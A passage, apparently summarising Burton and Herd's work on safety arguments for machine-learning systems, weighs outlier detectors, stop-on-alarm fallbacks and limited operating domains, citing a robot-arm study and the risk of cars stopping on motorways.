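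A fallback that depends on an alarm supports the argument less, since it does nothing when the detector misses an outlier. It still helps indirectly if stopping is safe and cheap, because the company can then tolerate more false alarms and set a stricter threshold, which will usually catch more outliers. But in the robot-arm study, stopping could have prevented only 27 of the 68 falls with the moving box, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a new accident.

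A limited operating domain reduces the number of surprises, and a separate monitor can check some of its limits, such as speed or weather. But engineers can write limits only for conditions they have thought of.

How much these measures can help depends on the application. Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is hard to understand but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with current methods. A narrow claim can still guide the decision then. If the system would be acceptable only with a detector that catches 95% of unforeseen dangers, and the evidence covers only five chosen changes, the manager should not deploy the system in that setting.
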